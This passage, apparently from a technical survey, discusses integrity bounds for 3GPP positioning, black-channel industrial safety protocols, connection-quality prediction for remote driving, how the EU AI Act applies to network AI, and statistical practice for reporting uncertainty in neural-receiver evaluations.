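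- The alert limit (AL) is the largest position error that the application can tolerate.
- The time to alert (TTA) is how long the error may exceed that limit before the system has to raise an alert.
- The target integrity risk (TIR) is the acceptable probability, per unit of time, that it fails to do so.
- The protection level (PL) is the system's own upper bound on its current error.

The application sets the first three, and the positioning system calculates the protection level. During its study of the subject, 3GPP settled on the condition that the protection level has to satisfy, where $\varepsilon$ is the true error:

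$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{per unit of time}}\big[(\varepsilon>\text{AL}\ \text{and}\ \text{PL}\le\text{AL})\ \text{for longer than TTA}\big]<\text{TIR}$$

A system violates this condition only when its position error is too large and its own bound still indicates that the position is safe to use. It can always comply by declaring the position unusable, much as a conformal predictor can avoid misses by returning every possible answer.

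Suppose an automated truck in a container port has an alert limit of 3 m. For simplicity, suppose also that the integrity risk is one in 10 million per position and the errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero. Such an error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations once in 10 million cases, so the protection level is 5.33 times the standard deviation. In the open, the standard deviation is 0.5 m and the protection level is 2.7 m, so the truck may use the position. Between tall stacks of containers, the receiver sees fewer satellites, the standard deviation rises to 0.7 m, and the protection level rises to 3.7 m. The receiver must then declare its position unusable, even if the true error is only 0.4 m.

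| Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | 0.4 m | Usable position |
| 3.7 m | 0.4 m | Position declared unusable, although it was good |
| 2.7 m | 2.9 m | Misleading information, but within the alert limit |
| 2.7 m | 3.5 m | Hazardously misleading information, unless an alert follows in time |

The last two terms come from definitions that 3GPP drafted during the study. Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), they distinguish wrong confidence that can hurt someone from other wrong confidence.

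The scheme depends on the stated standard deviation. If the receiver assumes 0.5 m in the open when the true value is 1 m, the protection level stays at 2.7 m and the truck keeps driving. The error then exceeds 3 m in 0.27% of positions, which is 27,000 times the target. A twofold error in the standard deviation might cause only a small loss in a decoder, but it removes nearly all of the protection here because the target lies so far out in the tail of the error distribution.

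### When the position data expire

Satellite receivers often get corrections from the network, for instance for errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits. 3GPP's *GNSS positioning methods* requires the network to supply integrity bounds on the errors that remain after correction. The network has to ensure that

$$\Pr\big(\text{error}>\text{bound for longer than TTA}\mid\text{not DNU}\big)\le\text{residual risk}+\text{IR}_{\text{allocation}}$$

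where DNU stands for a "do not use" flag. The bound is the mean error plus a number of standard deviations that depends on $\text{IR}_{\text{allocation}}$, the part of the total risk that the receiver assigns to this source of error. The residual risk can cover faults, such as a failing satellite clock, that the Gaussian formula leaves out. If the network cannot meet the condition, it must set the flag.

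The bounds also expire after twice the update interval of the corrections, so with an update every five seconds they last ten seconds. If the truck loses its data connection for 12 seconds, it has no valid bound for the last two and cannot calculate a protection level from these corrections. It must then declare the position unusable unless it has another source of integrity information.

If the network sends corrections without the part of the message that carries alerts, the receiver must by default treat the corrections as safe to use. Only the expiry time then limits how long the receiver can rely on old data.

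The party that calculates the uncertainty does not need to know how much the application can tolerate. In a discussion recorded in May 2022, 3GPP (2022) agreed that a phone can report its protection level without knowing the alert limit, and that the location server can compare the two. The same protection level of 2.7 m may then be good enough for a truck but too uncertain for a crane. The confidence value in network analytics allows a similar division of work, but it has no agreed meaning as a probability, so it sets no requirement that a supplier could fail to meet.

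3GPP first wrote its integrity rules for satellite positioning, but *TS 38.305* (2025), a draft for Release 19, also has a general integrity clause outside the satellite chapter. Extending the practice to a learned positioning model would require a trustworthy bound on the model's rare large errors. Without assumptions about the tail of the error distribution, conformal prediction would need about 10 million calibration cases for a risk of one in 10 million. The specification requires the network to stay within the stated risk, but this requirement is not evidence that a particular provider's bounds do so. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 30 million independent positions without a failure.

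### Safety protocols that do not trust the channel

Factory engineers handle uncertain communication differently, by assuming nothing about the channel. In the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61784-3 family of standards, a safety layer in the sender and receiver checks every message itself. Engineers call everything in between a black channel, whether a cable, a Wi-Fi link or a 5G network with a neural receiver.

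IEC (2024) lists the main checks for one family of factory networks. Sequence numbers reveal lost, repeated or reordered messages, and connection identifiers reveal messages from the wrong sender. A checksum detects changed bits, and a watchdog timer detects messages that arrive late or not at all. When a check fails, the machine goes into its safe state. Phoenix Contact, a manufacturer of such equipment, writes in *Black channel principle* that this has the same effect as pressing the emergency stop, with all the module's safe outputs switched off.

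The required failure rate depends on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the machine's safety function. *Towards Functional Safety in Dynamic Distributed Systems* gives the limits for functions in continuous use. The probability of a dangerous failure must be below $10^{-7}$ per hour at SIL 3 and below $10^{-8}$ per hour at SIL 4. By convention, communication may account for only 1% of the limit, or $10^{-9}$ per hour at SIL 3.

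*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a wireless protocol designed for bit error rates of up to 0.5, at which the received bits are effectively random. Random bits pass a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A machine that relied on such a checksum alone could process at most about four corrupted messages an hour if undetected errors were to stay within $10^{-9}$ per hour. At 50 messages a second, a completely broken channel would deliver 180,000 an hour. Stopping the machine after a detected error reduces the number of corrupted messages it processes, which helps keep it within the limit.

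This calculation does not rely on the radio's own checksum, its retransmissions or the quality of its log-likelihood ratios (LLRs). An overconfident neural receiver can lose messages and stop the machine, but it is extremely unlikely to make the machine accept a corrupted command. To assess the second risk, the safety engineer doesn't need to know whether the receiver is calibrated.

Direct testing cannot confirm such low rates. Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation. IEC (2024) therefore includes mathematical models for estimating the residual error rate. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) describes equipment for assessing error probabilities and failures per hour over two wireless technologies. Such a testbed can check the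 models' assumptions, for instance by deliberately corrupting messages, but the final figure is still calculated.

### Needless stops and wrong content

Stopping a machine protects people but reduces output. Suppose a machine receives 50 messages a second and stops when five in a row are missing. At the general loss target for ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC), it would practically never stop if losses were independent, but it would stop about every five and a half hours if they came in bursts of ten. A factory operator therefore needs to know how long interruptions last as well as the loss rate.

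An attacker can exploit this too, because a jammer can stop the machine just by blocking the messages, without defeating any of the checks. In slides for a 2024 summit on 6G, KTH (2024), the technical university in Stockholm, lists safety and resilience against jamming without a loss of availability as a gap still to close. Mahmood, López and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Connectivity for Industrial Wireless Communication Networks*, likewise argue that URLLC covers only part of the problem and that 6G has to address reliability, availability, safety and security together. Frequent stops can also create a safety problem if workers start bypassing the protection to keep the line running.

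The safety layer also checks only that a message was transported correctly. If a learned positioning model places a robot five metres from its true position, the sender adds a valid checksum and sequence number to the wrong position, and the receiver accepts it. An untrusted-channel protocol therefore doesn't replace positioning integrity, which deals with this kind of error.

Some functions have no safe stopped state. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so if it loses navigation integrity during a landing, the crew abandons the approach and climbs. This works because they planned it beforehand. A remotely driven car can stop, but a sudden stop in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on for a few seconds.

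### Predicted service quality for vehicles and trains

A remote driving service benefits from knowing about a weak connection before the car reaches it. 3GPP's *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS* requires that a 5G system be able to predict changes in data rate, latency and reliability for an individual device and share these predictions with an authorised outside company. A related notice of a coming change must include its expected time and place. 3GPP wrote these requirements for applications that transfer AI models, but a remote driving service needs the same information. The analytics function also predicts whether service quality in an area will fall below a chosen threshold.

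A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. The table assumes two seconds for the warning to arrive and take effect, followed by gentle braking at 2 m/s² to a standstill.

| Speed | Warning needed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 9 seconds ahead | 76 m |
| 100 km/h | 16 seconds ahead | 248 m |

3GPP's requirement includes the expected time of the change but does not guarantee 16 seconds' notice. Predicting 16 seconds ahead is also harder than predicting milliseconds ahead, as receivers and schedulers do, because a truck that will block the signal may not yet be near the car.

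False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the network makes a new prediction every second and a serious drop in quality occurs once in ten hours of driving. If only 0.1% of the predictions are false alarms, the car gets 36 false warnings and at most one correct one in those ten hours. A predictor that gave each warning 90% confidence would be badly overconfident, even though more than 99.8% of its predictions are right. The remote driver would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

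The problem is easier for trains. In the European Train Control System's Level 2, a control centre sends each train a movement authority by radio, which is permission to travel up to a certain point. The on-board computer stores it and makes sure that the train can stop before that point. The permission remains valid if the radio fails, so a train at 160 km/h with 5 km of permission left, and brakes that slow it by 0.7 m/s², can continue for about 80 seconds before it has to brake. The railway can also set a time limit for missing messages and choose whether the train then applies normal braking, applies emergency braking or does not react.

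The train doesn't need a prediction of radio quality because the stored permission gives it time. A remotely driven car depends on live video and a live driver, so it would need an on-board system that can pull over by itself to have a similar reserve. If the car has such a system, a missed warning causes a delay or an awkward stop. Otherwise, people's safety depends partly on the prediction, which would have to meet the low error rates that the safety standards require.

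### Functional-safety guidance on AI

Functional safety engineering deals with systems whose correct operation prevents harm. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, predates most of deep learning. The 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published newer guidance as ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes methods without imposing requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function, including uses that the design separates from the function so that they cannot affect it.

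When a neural receiver runs below a safety protocol that treats the channel as untrusted, the safety calculation assumes nothing about the receiver. But if a model decides whether a machine may keep moving, its supplier has to show that dangerous errors are rare enough, and neither a low average error nor a good expected calibration error (ECE) is sufficient to show this. Most designs avoid this problem by leaving the decision to stop with conventional logic and using AI to make stops less frequent.

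### The EU AI Act and mobile networks

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, which can include AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. This infrastructure includes public communications networks, through a reference in the European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarizes the European Commission's draft guidelines as setting a three-part test. The system must serve as a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of the infrastructure, and a member state must have designated the operator as a critical entity.

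Most models that mobile networks use would fail the first part. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists network optimisation and network load prediction as outside the category. Its example inside the category is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Commission also excludes a forecast of electricity grid imbalances, even though its errors could affect the grid's stability, because the link to potential harm is indirect. By the same reasoning, a traffic forecast whose errors delay urgent packets would not be high-risk.

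AI systems can also be regulated as safety components of products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Under the recitals, systems intended solely for performance optimisation don't have a safety function. A predictor on which a remotely driven vehicle depends might still meet the definition, even if its supplier sold it as an optimisation tool, because its failure could endanger health, safety or property. The guidance so far doesn't settle such a case.

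| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation entered into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, including critical digital infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |

As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to any network or product. Systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment moves the detailed requirements for machinery into the machinery rules, which the Commission must extend to high-risk AI by 2 August 2028. Aviation, rail and road vehicles also have their own rules, and the Act's requirements apply to them mainly through those rules.

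Once the rules apply, suppliers will have to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. The Act also requires robustness, which may be achieved through measures such as backup plans. It does not explicitly require calibrated confidence. Technical standards could add that requirement, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has been published. It covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

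Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. The definition, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports could supply some of the failure records that researchers lack. But the Commission's examples suggest that learned schedulers and link adaptation are not high-risk. If so, their suppliers will not have to report the outages they cause under this rule.

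## Reporting uncertainty alongside accuracy in published evaluations

An accuracy figure on its own tells a safety engineer little, whether it comes from a supplier's declaration under the AI Act or from a research paper. A complete result also states:

- an interval on the error rate, because a short test can miss failures
- the variation between training runs, because the next trained network may be worse
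- calibration, if another component acts on the confidence values
- coverage and the size of the prediction sets, if the system uses them
- performance under named shifts, such as a delay spread of 450 to 500 ns instead of 40 to 50 ns

Existing guidance covers only part of this list. The 2023 guidelines by Akrout and colleagues leave out confidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) lists ten minimum requirements for young engineers, including strong baselines, repeated runs, 95% intervals and an account of where the method does not help. The tutorial recommends measuring calibration for models that output probabilities, but does not include it among the ten.

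### Intervals on an error rate

Suppose $k$ of $n$ independent blocks fail, so the measured block error rate (BLER) is $\hat p=k/n$. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If a receiver fails to decode 20 of 200 test blocks, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its block error rate runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. Two receivers that both fail on 10% of blocks in such a test could therefore have true error rates that differ by a factor of two.

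The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, shrinks to zero width when no block fails, as if the test had proved the receiver perfect. The earlier calculation for acceptance testing gives a better bound. If the true BLER is $p$, all 200 blocks succeed with probability $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.0149$$

so 200 blocks without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the BLER is below about 1.5%. For larger tests the bound is close to $3/n$. A curve that drops off the bottom of a plot after 10,000 clean blocks supports a BLER of at most 3 in 10,000, however steeply it was falling.

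### Errors that come in clusters

Both calculations assume independent trials, but the bits of one codeword are not independent, because hundreds may be wrong together when decoding fails and none are wrong when it succeeds. Obeed and Jian therefore computed their intervals over codewords, and found that a bit-level interval could be up to 20 times too narrow. If failures are rare and each failed codeword has about $m$ wrong bits, the bit-level interval is too narrow by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, so a factor of 20 corresponds to about 400 wrong bits per failure.

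The receiver's lowest reported bit error rate after decoding was 4.8 in a million, at 10 dB before the channel shift, with an interval from 0.1 to 27 in a million. A single failed codeword would produce those limits. With 800 codewords of about 2,300 information bits each, the estimate would rest on about nine wrong bits. Treating those bit errors as independent would give a narrower interval, from about 2 to 9 in a million, and make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

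Krishnamachari describes a researcher who simulates a million packets in one run, with one channel, and reports a tiny standard error because $n$ is a million. Treating these packets as independent samples is called pseudoreplication, because they are repeated observations of one experimental unit. The safest remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and compute the confidence interval across runs. The bootstrap, which recomputes a result on random resamples of the data, should also resample whole runs instead of packets. For a drive test, the independent unit might be a route or a day.

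Evaluations have to split training and test data by whole units, such as recordings. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) examined models that identify drones by their radio signals. On a public dataset, accuracy fell from 74% to chance when no recording contributed to both training and testing. Even a carefully computed interval around the 74% would not have revealed the problem.

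### Comparing two receivers

Suppose a conventional receiver loses 100 of 1,000 slots and a neural one loses 80. If each was tested on a different set of 1,000 slots, the 95% interval on the difference would be 2 percentage points plus or minus 2.5, which includes zero. Now suppose both processed the same slots, and the neural receiver lost 75 of the 100 slots that the conventional one lost, plus 5 others. The comparison then depends only on the 30 slots where their results differ, and the interval narrows to 2 points plus or minus 1.1. Readers cannot calculate this narrower interval if a paper reports only the two error rates.

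Claims of equal performance also need an interval. In the ten tied scenarios in *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, the two receivers' 10% BLER thresholds agree to within about 0.1 dB, but each threshold has a standard error of about 0.3 dB. If those errors were independent, the interval on the difference would be about ±0.8 dB, which supports a tie to within 1 dB but not to within 0.1 dB. Both receivers processed the same slots, so a paired analysis might give a narrower interval. Krishnamachari advises fixing the largest acceptable gap before the experiment and then checking that the whole interval lies within it.

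### Variation between training runs

Testing one network on more blocks narrows the confidence interval for that network only. Obeed and Jian repeated one adaptation experiment three times and reported an average bit error rate of $6.2\times10^{-4}$, with an interval from $5.7\times10^{-4}$ to $6.7\times10^{-4}$. Because three values give a poor estimate of the spread, the usual formula multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of 1.96. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten runs and regards 30 as comfortable. Repetitions that start from the same trained network measure only the variation caused by the channel and noise, so measuring the effect of training requires retraining the network for each run.

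Raina and colleagues averaged their results over several runs, but an average can mislead. If nine networks lose 0.1% of blocks and the tenth loses 10%, the average is about 1.1%, which is far from the loss rate of any of them. An operator installs only one network, so papers should report the worst run as well as the mean.

Evaluations should also report failed runs. Krishnamachari recommends writing down the rule for excluding a run before seeing any results, and reporting how many runs the rule removed. If a paper left out failures like the near-random DeepRx copies in Nokia's early test without saying so, it would hide the risk an operator takes by retraining.

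### Why calibration error hides rare failures

Suppose a predictor gives every transmission a failure risk of one in a million when the true risk is one in a thousand. This error adds at most 0.001 to the expected calibration error (ECE), which is less than the 0.0012 that Obeed and Jian measured for a receiver they reasonably considered well calibrated.

Proper scores are an alternative. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table compares the expected values when the true risk is one in a thousand.

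| Measure | Stated risk of 1 in 1,000 | Stated risk of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.000999 |
| Brier score | 0.000999 | 0.001000 |
| Log score | 0.0079 | 0.0138 |
| Actual failures per predicted failure | 1 | 1,000 |

The Brier score hardly moves, as in the interference task of Su and colleagues. The log score rises by three quarters, but almost all of the rise comes from the few failures, so a test must include enough failures to detect it. A test of 1,000 transmissions has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the overconfident predictor gets the better log score. The log score also becomes infinite if the predictor assigns zero risk to a transmission that fails. Isotonic regression can produce such zeros when its lowest step contains no failures.

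The last row is a check on the tail. It takes only the cases whose stated risk is low enough to trigger an action and compares the number of failures with the number the predictor implied. This check can expose overconfidence with relatively few transmissions. If the stated risk of one in a million were right, 3,000 transmissions would have only a 0.3% chance of containing a failure. At the true risk of one in a thousand, the chance is 95%. Confirming the stated risk takes far more data, about three million independent transmissions without a failure. The check also ignores cases above the cutoff, where an exaggerated risk wastes capacity, and because it averages over users, it can miss a small group whose links fail far more often than the rest.

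### Reliability diagrams for small probabilities

An ordinary reliability diagram with ten equal bins puts every risk below 10% into the first bin, so a predicted risk of 5% and one of one in a million end up together. Raina and colleagues used logarithmic bins instead, with edges at

$$1,\quad 10^{-1/2},\quad 10^{-1},\quad 10^{-3/2},\quad 10^{-2},\ \dots$$

which gives two bins for every factor of ten. The diagram then shows whether stated risks of 1% and 0.1% are right separately.

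Each run evaluated calibration on 10,000 samples. Even if every sample had fallen into the bin for predicted outage probabilities just below one in 10,000, that bin would have contained at most one outage on average for a calibrated predictor. An observed frequency of zero there is therefore weak evidence about calibration, and a logarithmic axis cannot display it. Evaluations should report the number of cases in each bin and an interval for the observed frequency.

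The choice of bins can also change a reliability diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), diagrams of rain forecasts for Niamey differ when they use nine, ten or eleven equal bins. The paper instead uses isotonic regression to choose the bins from the data, and draws a band that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecast would produce by chance. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, a curve that leaves the band suggests miscalibration, not just estimation noise. A miscalibrated forecast may still produce a curve inside the band if the test set is small.

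### Coverage and named shifts

A coverage figure should be reported with the set size and the number of independent cases. Obeed and Jian built intervals that estimate the receiver's loss from its pilots alone, and 96.8% of them contained the true value, compared with a nominal 95%. They drew 500 random sets of pilots on each of 320 received slots, so the 160,000 intervals come from only 320 independent slots.

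When a paper tests a model under distribution shift, readers need to know which quantity changed and its values before and after, not only that the model is "robust to mobility". Obeed and Jian, for example, varied the user's speed between 0 and 30 m/s, along with the delay spread. Without adaptation, the bit error rate rose to $7\times10^{-3}$ at the speed peaks.

Elnashar's 16 scenarios are also precisely named, but each changes only one setting from the baseline. Krishnamachari warns that such a design cannot detect interactions between settings. No scenario combines the third pilot symbol that made the neural receiver fail with the 500 Hz Doppler shift that made the conventional one fail. An engineer would want to see this combination tested, because a network would have the most reason to add pilots when vehicles are moving fast.

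### What recent papers report

The table covers some of the main experimental papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed above. A dash indicates no claim either way. The papers are not a representative sample of the field, and several were chosen because they study uncertainty, so the table probably overstates how often published evaluations report it.

| Work | Interval on errors | Repeated runs | Calibration | Coverage | Shift tests | Public code |
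|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeed and Jian, on adaptation | Yes, by codeword | 3 | ECE and temperature | 96.8% at a nominal 95% | Delay spread and speed | No link |
| *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* | Standard error of 0.3 dB | One fixed network | No | No | 15 changed settings | Public network, no address for the benchmark |
| Raina and colleagues | Averages only | 10 trainings | Brier score, log score, logarithmic diagrams | No | No | Yes |
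| *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* | – | 500 random splits | Brier score | Yes | No | – |
| Wiesmayr and colleagues, on site-specific training | No | – | No | No | Recordings six months apart | Yes |
| Luostari and colleagues, on eight sites | No | 5 trainings | No | No | Eight sites | – |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Number not stated | No | No | Five positions | – |
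| Ford and colleagues | No | – | No | No | Simulation to laboratory | – |
| Wadud and colleagues | – | 20 simulations | – | 94.7% at a nominal 95% | – | – |

Among the receiver studies, only Obeed and Jian give an interval on the error rate after decoding. They come closest to a complete report and list their settings in enough detail for someone to rebuild the experiment, but all their channels are simulated. The tests on real signals provide better evidence about shift than any simulation can, but they include no calibration results.

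### Audits of code and data

Published audits of the field track the availability of code and data, which is easier to count than good uncertainty intervals. Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, reviewed studies that predict measures of network performance such as latency and data rate. Of these studies, 13 provide code (about 8%) and 33 provide data (about 20%). *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pre-trained models for radio signals, lists 66 dataset entries, 22 of them explicitly public. *Machine Learning for Wireless Link Quality Estimation* (2018) had already found the same problem. Only three of the works it covered were easy to reproduce, and this was because they used public measurements.

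Neighbouring fields release code more often, but the exact gap is uncertain. According to *RepLLM* (2025), 39% of papers at SIGCOMM and 37% at NSDI, two leading conferences on computer networks, released source code between 2016 and 2025. *Position* (2026) reports a share of about 50% for leading machine-learning and vision conferences, but cites another inspection of three 2024 conferences that found 20%, so the result evidently depends heavily on the counting method. The survey by Mehrnia and colleagues also goes back to 2000, when releasing code was less common.

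*Position* adds that many papers publish training code without the trained weights. The weights matter for a neural receiver because retraining produces a different network. Elnashar could find the failure with three pilot symbols because MathWorks had published a trained network.

### One result written twice

Elnashar's test at a delay spread of 100 ns makes a typical headline:

> A neural receiver needs 2 dB less signal than a conventional receiver.

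A safety engineer would need something more like this:

In simulation, one pre-trained neural receiver reached a BLER of 10% at 10.3 dB, compared with 12.3 dB for a conventional receiver. The stated standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.8 dB for this gain, if they are independent, and the 2 dB steps between simulated signal levels add to the uncertainty. The result applies to 16-QAM, a delay spread of 100 ns, a single user below walking pace, two receiving antennas, perfect synchronization and no retransmissions. The neural receiver showed no measurable gain in ten of 16 scenarios. With QPSK, it needed 1.9 dB more signal than the conventional receiver. With three pilot symbols per slot, which the 5G standard allows, it lost every block from 4 dB upwards while its LLR magnitudes looked normal. A fallback detector caught most of these failures, but it often chose the wrong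 receiver at a Doppler shift of 500 Hz. The study did not measure the calibration of the LLRs, the variation between trained networks or performance on real signals. It simulated only 200 slots per signal level, so it cannot show a BLER below about 1.5% and provides no evidence for a link that must lose no more than one message in 100,000.
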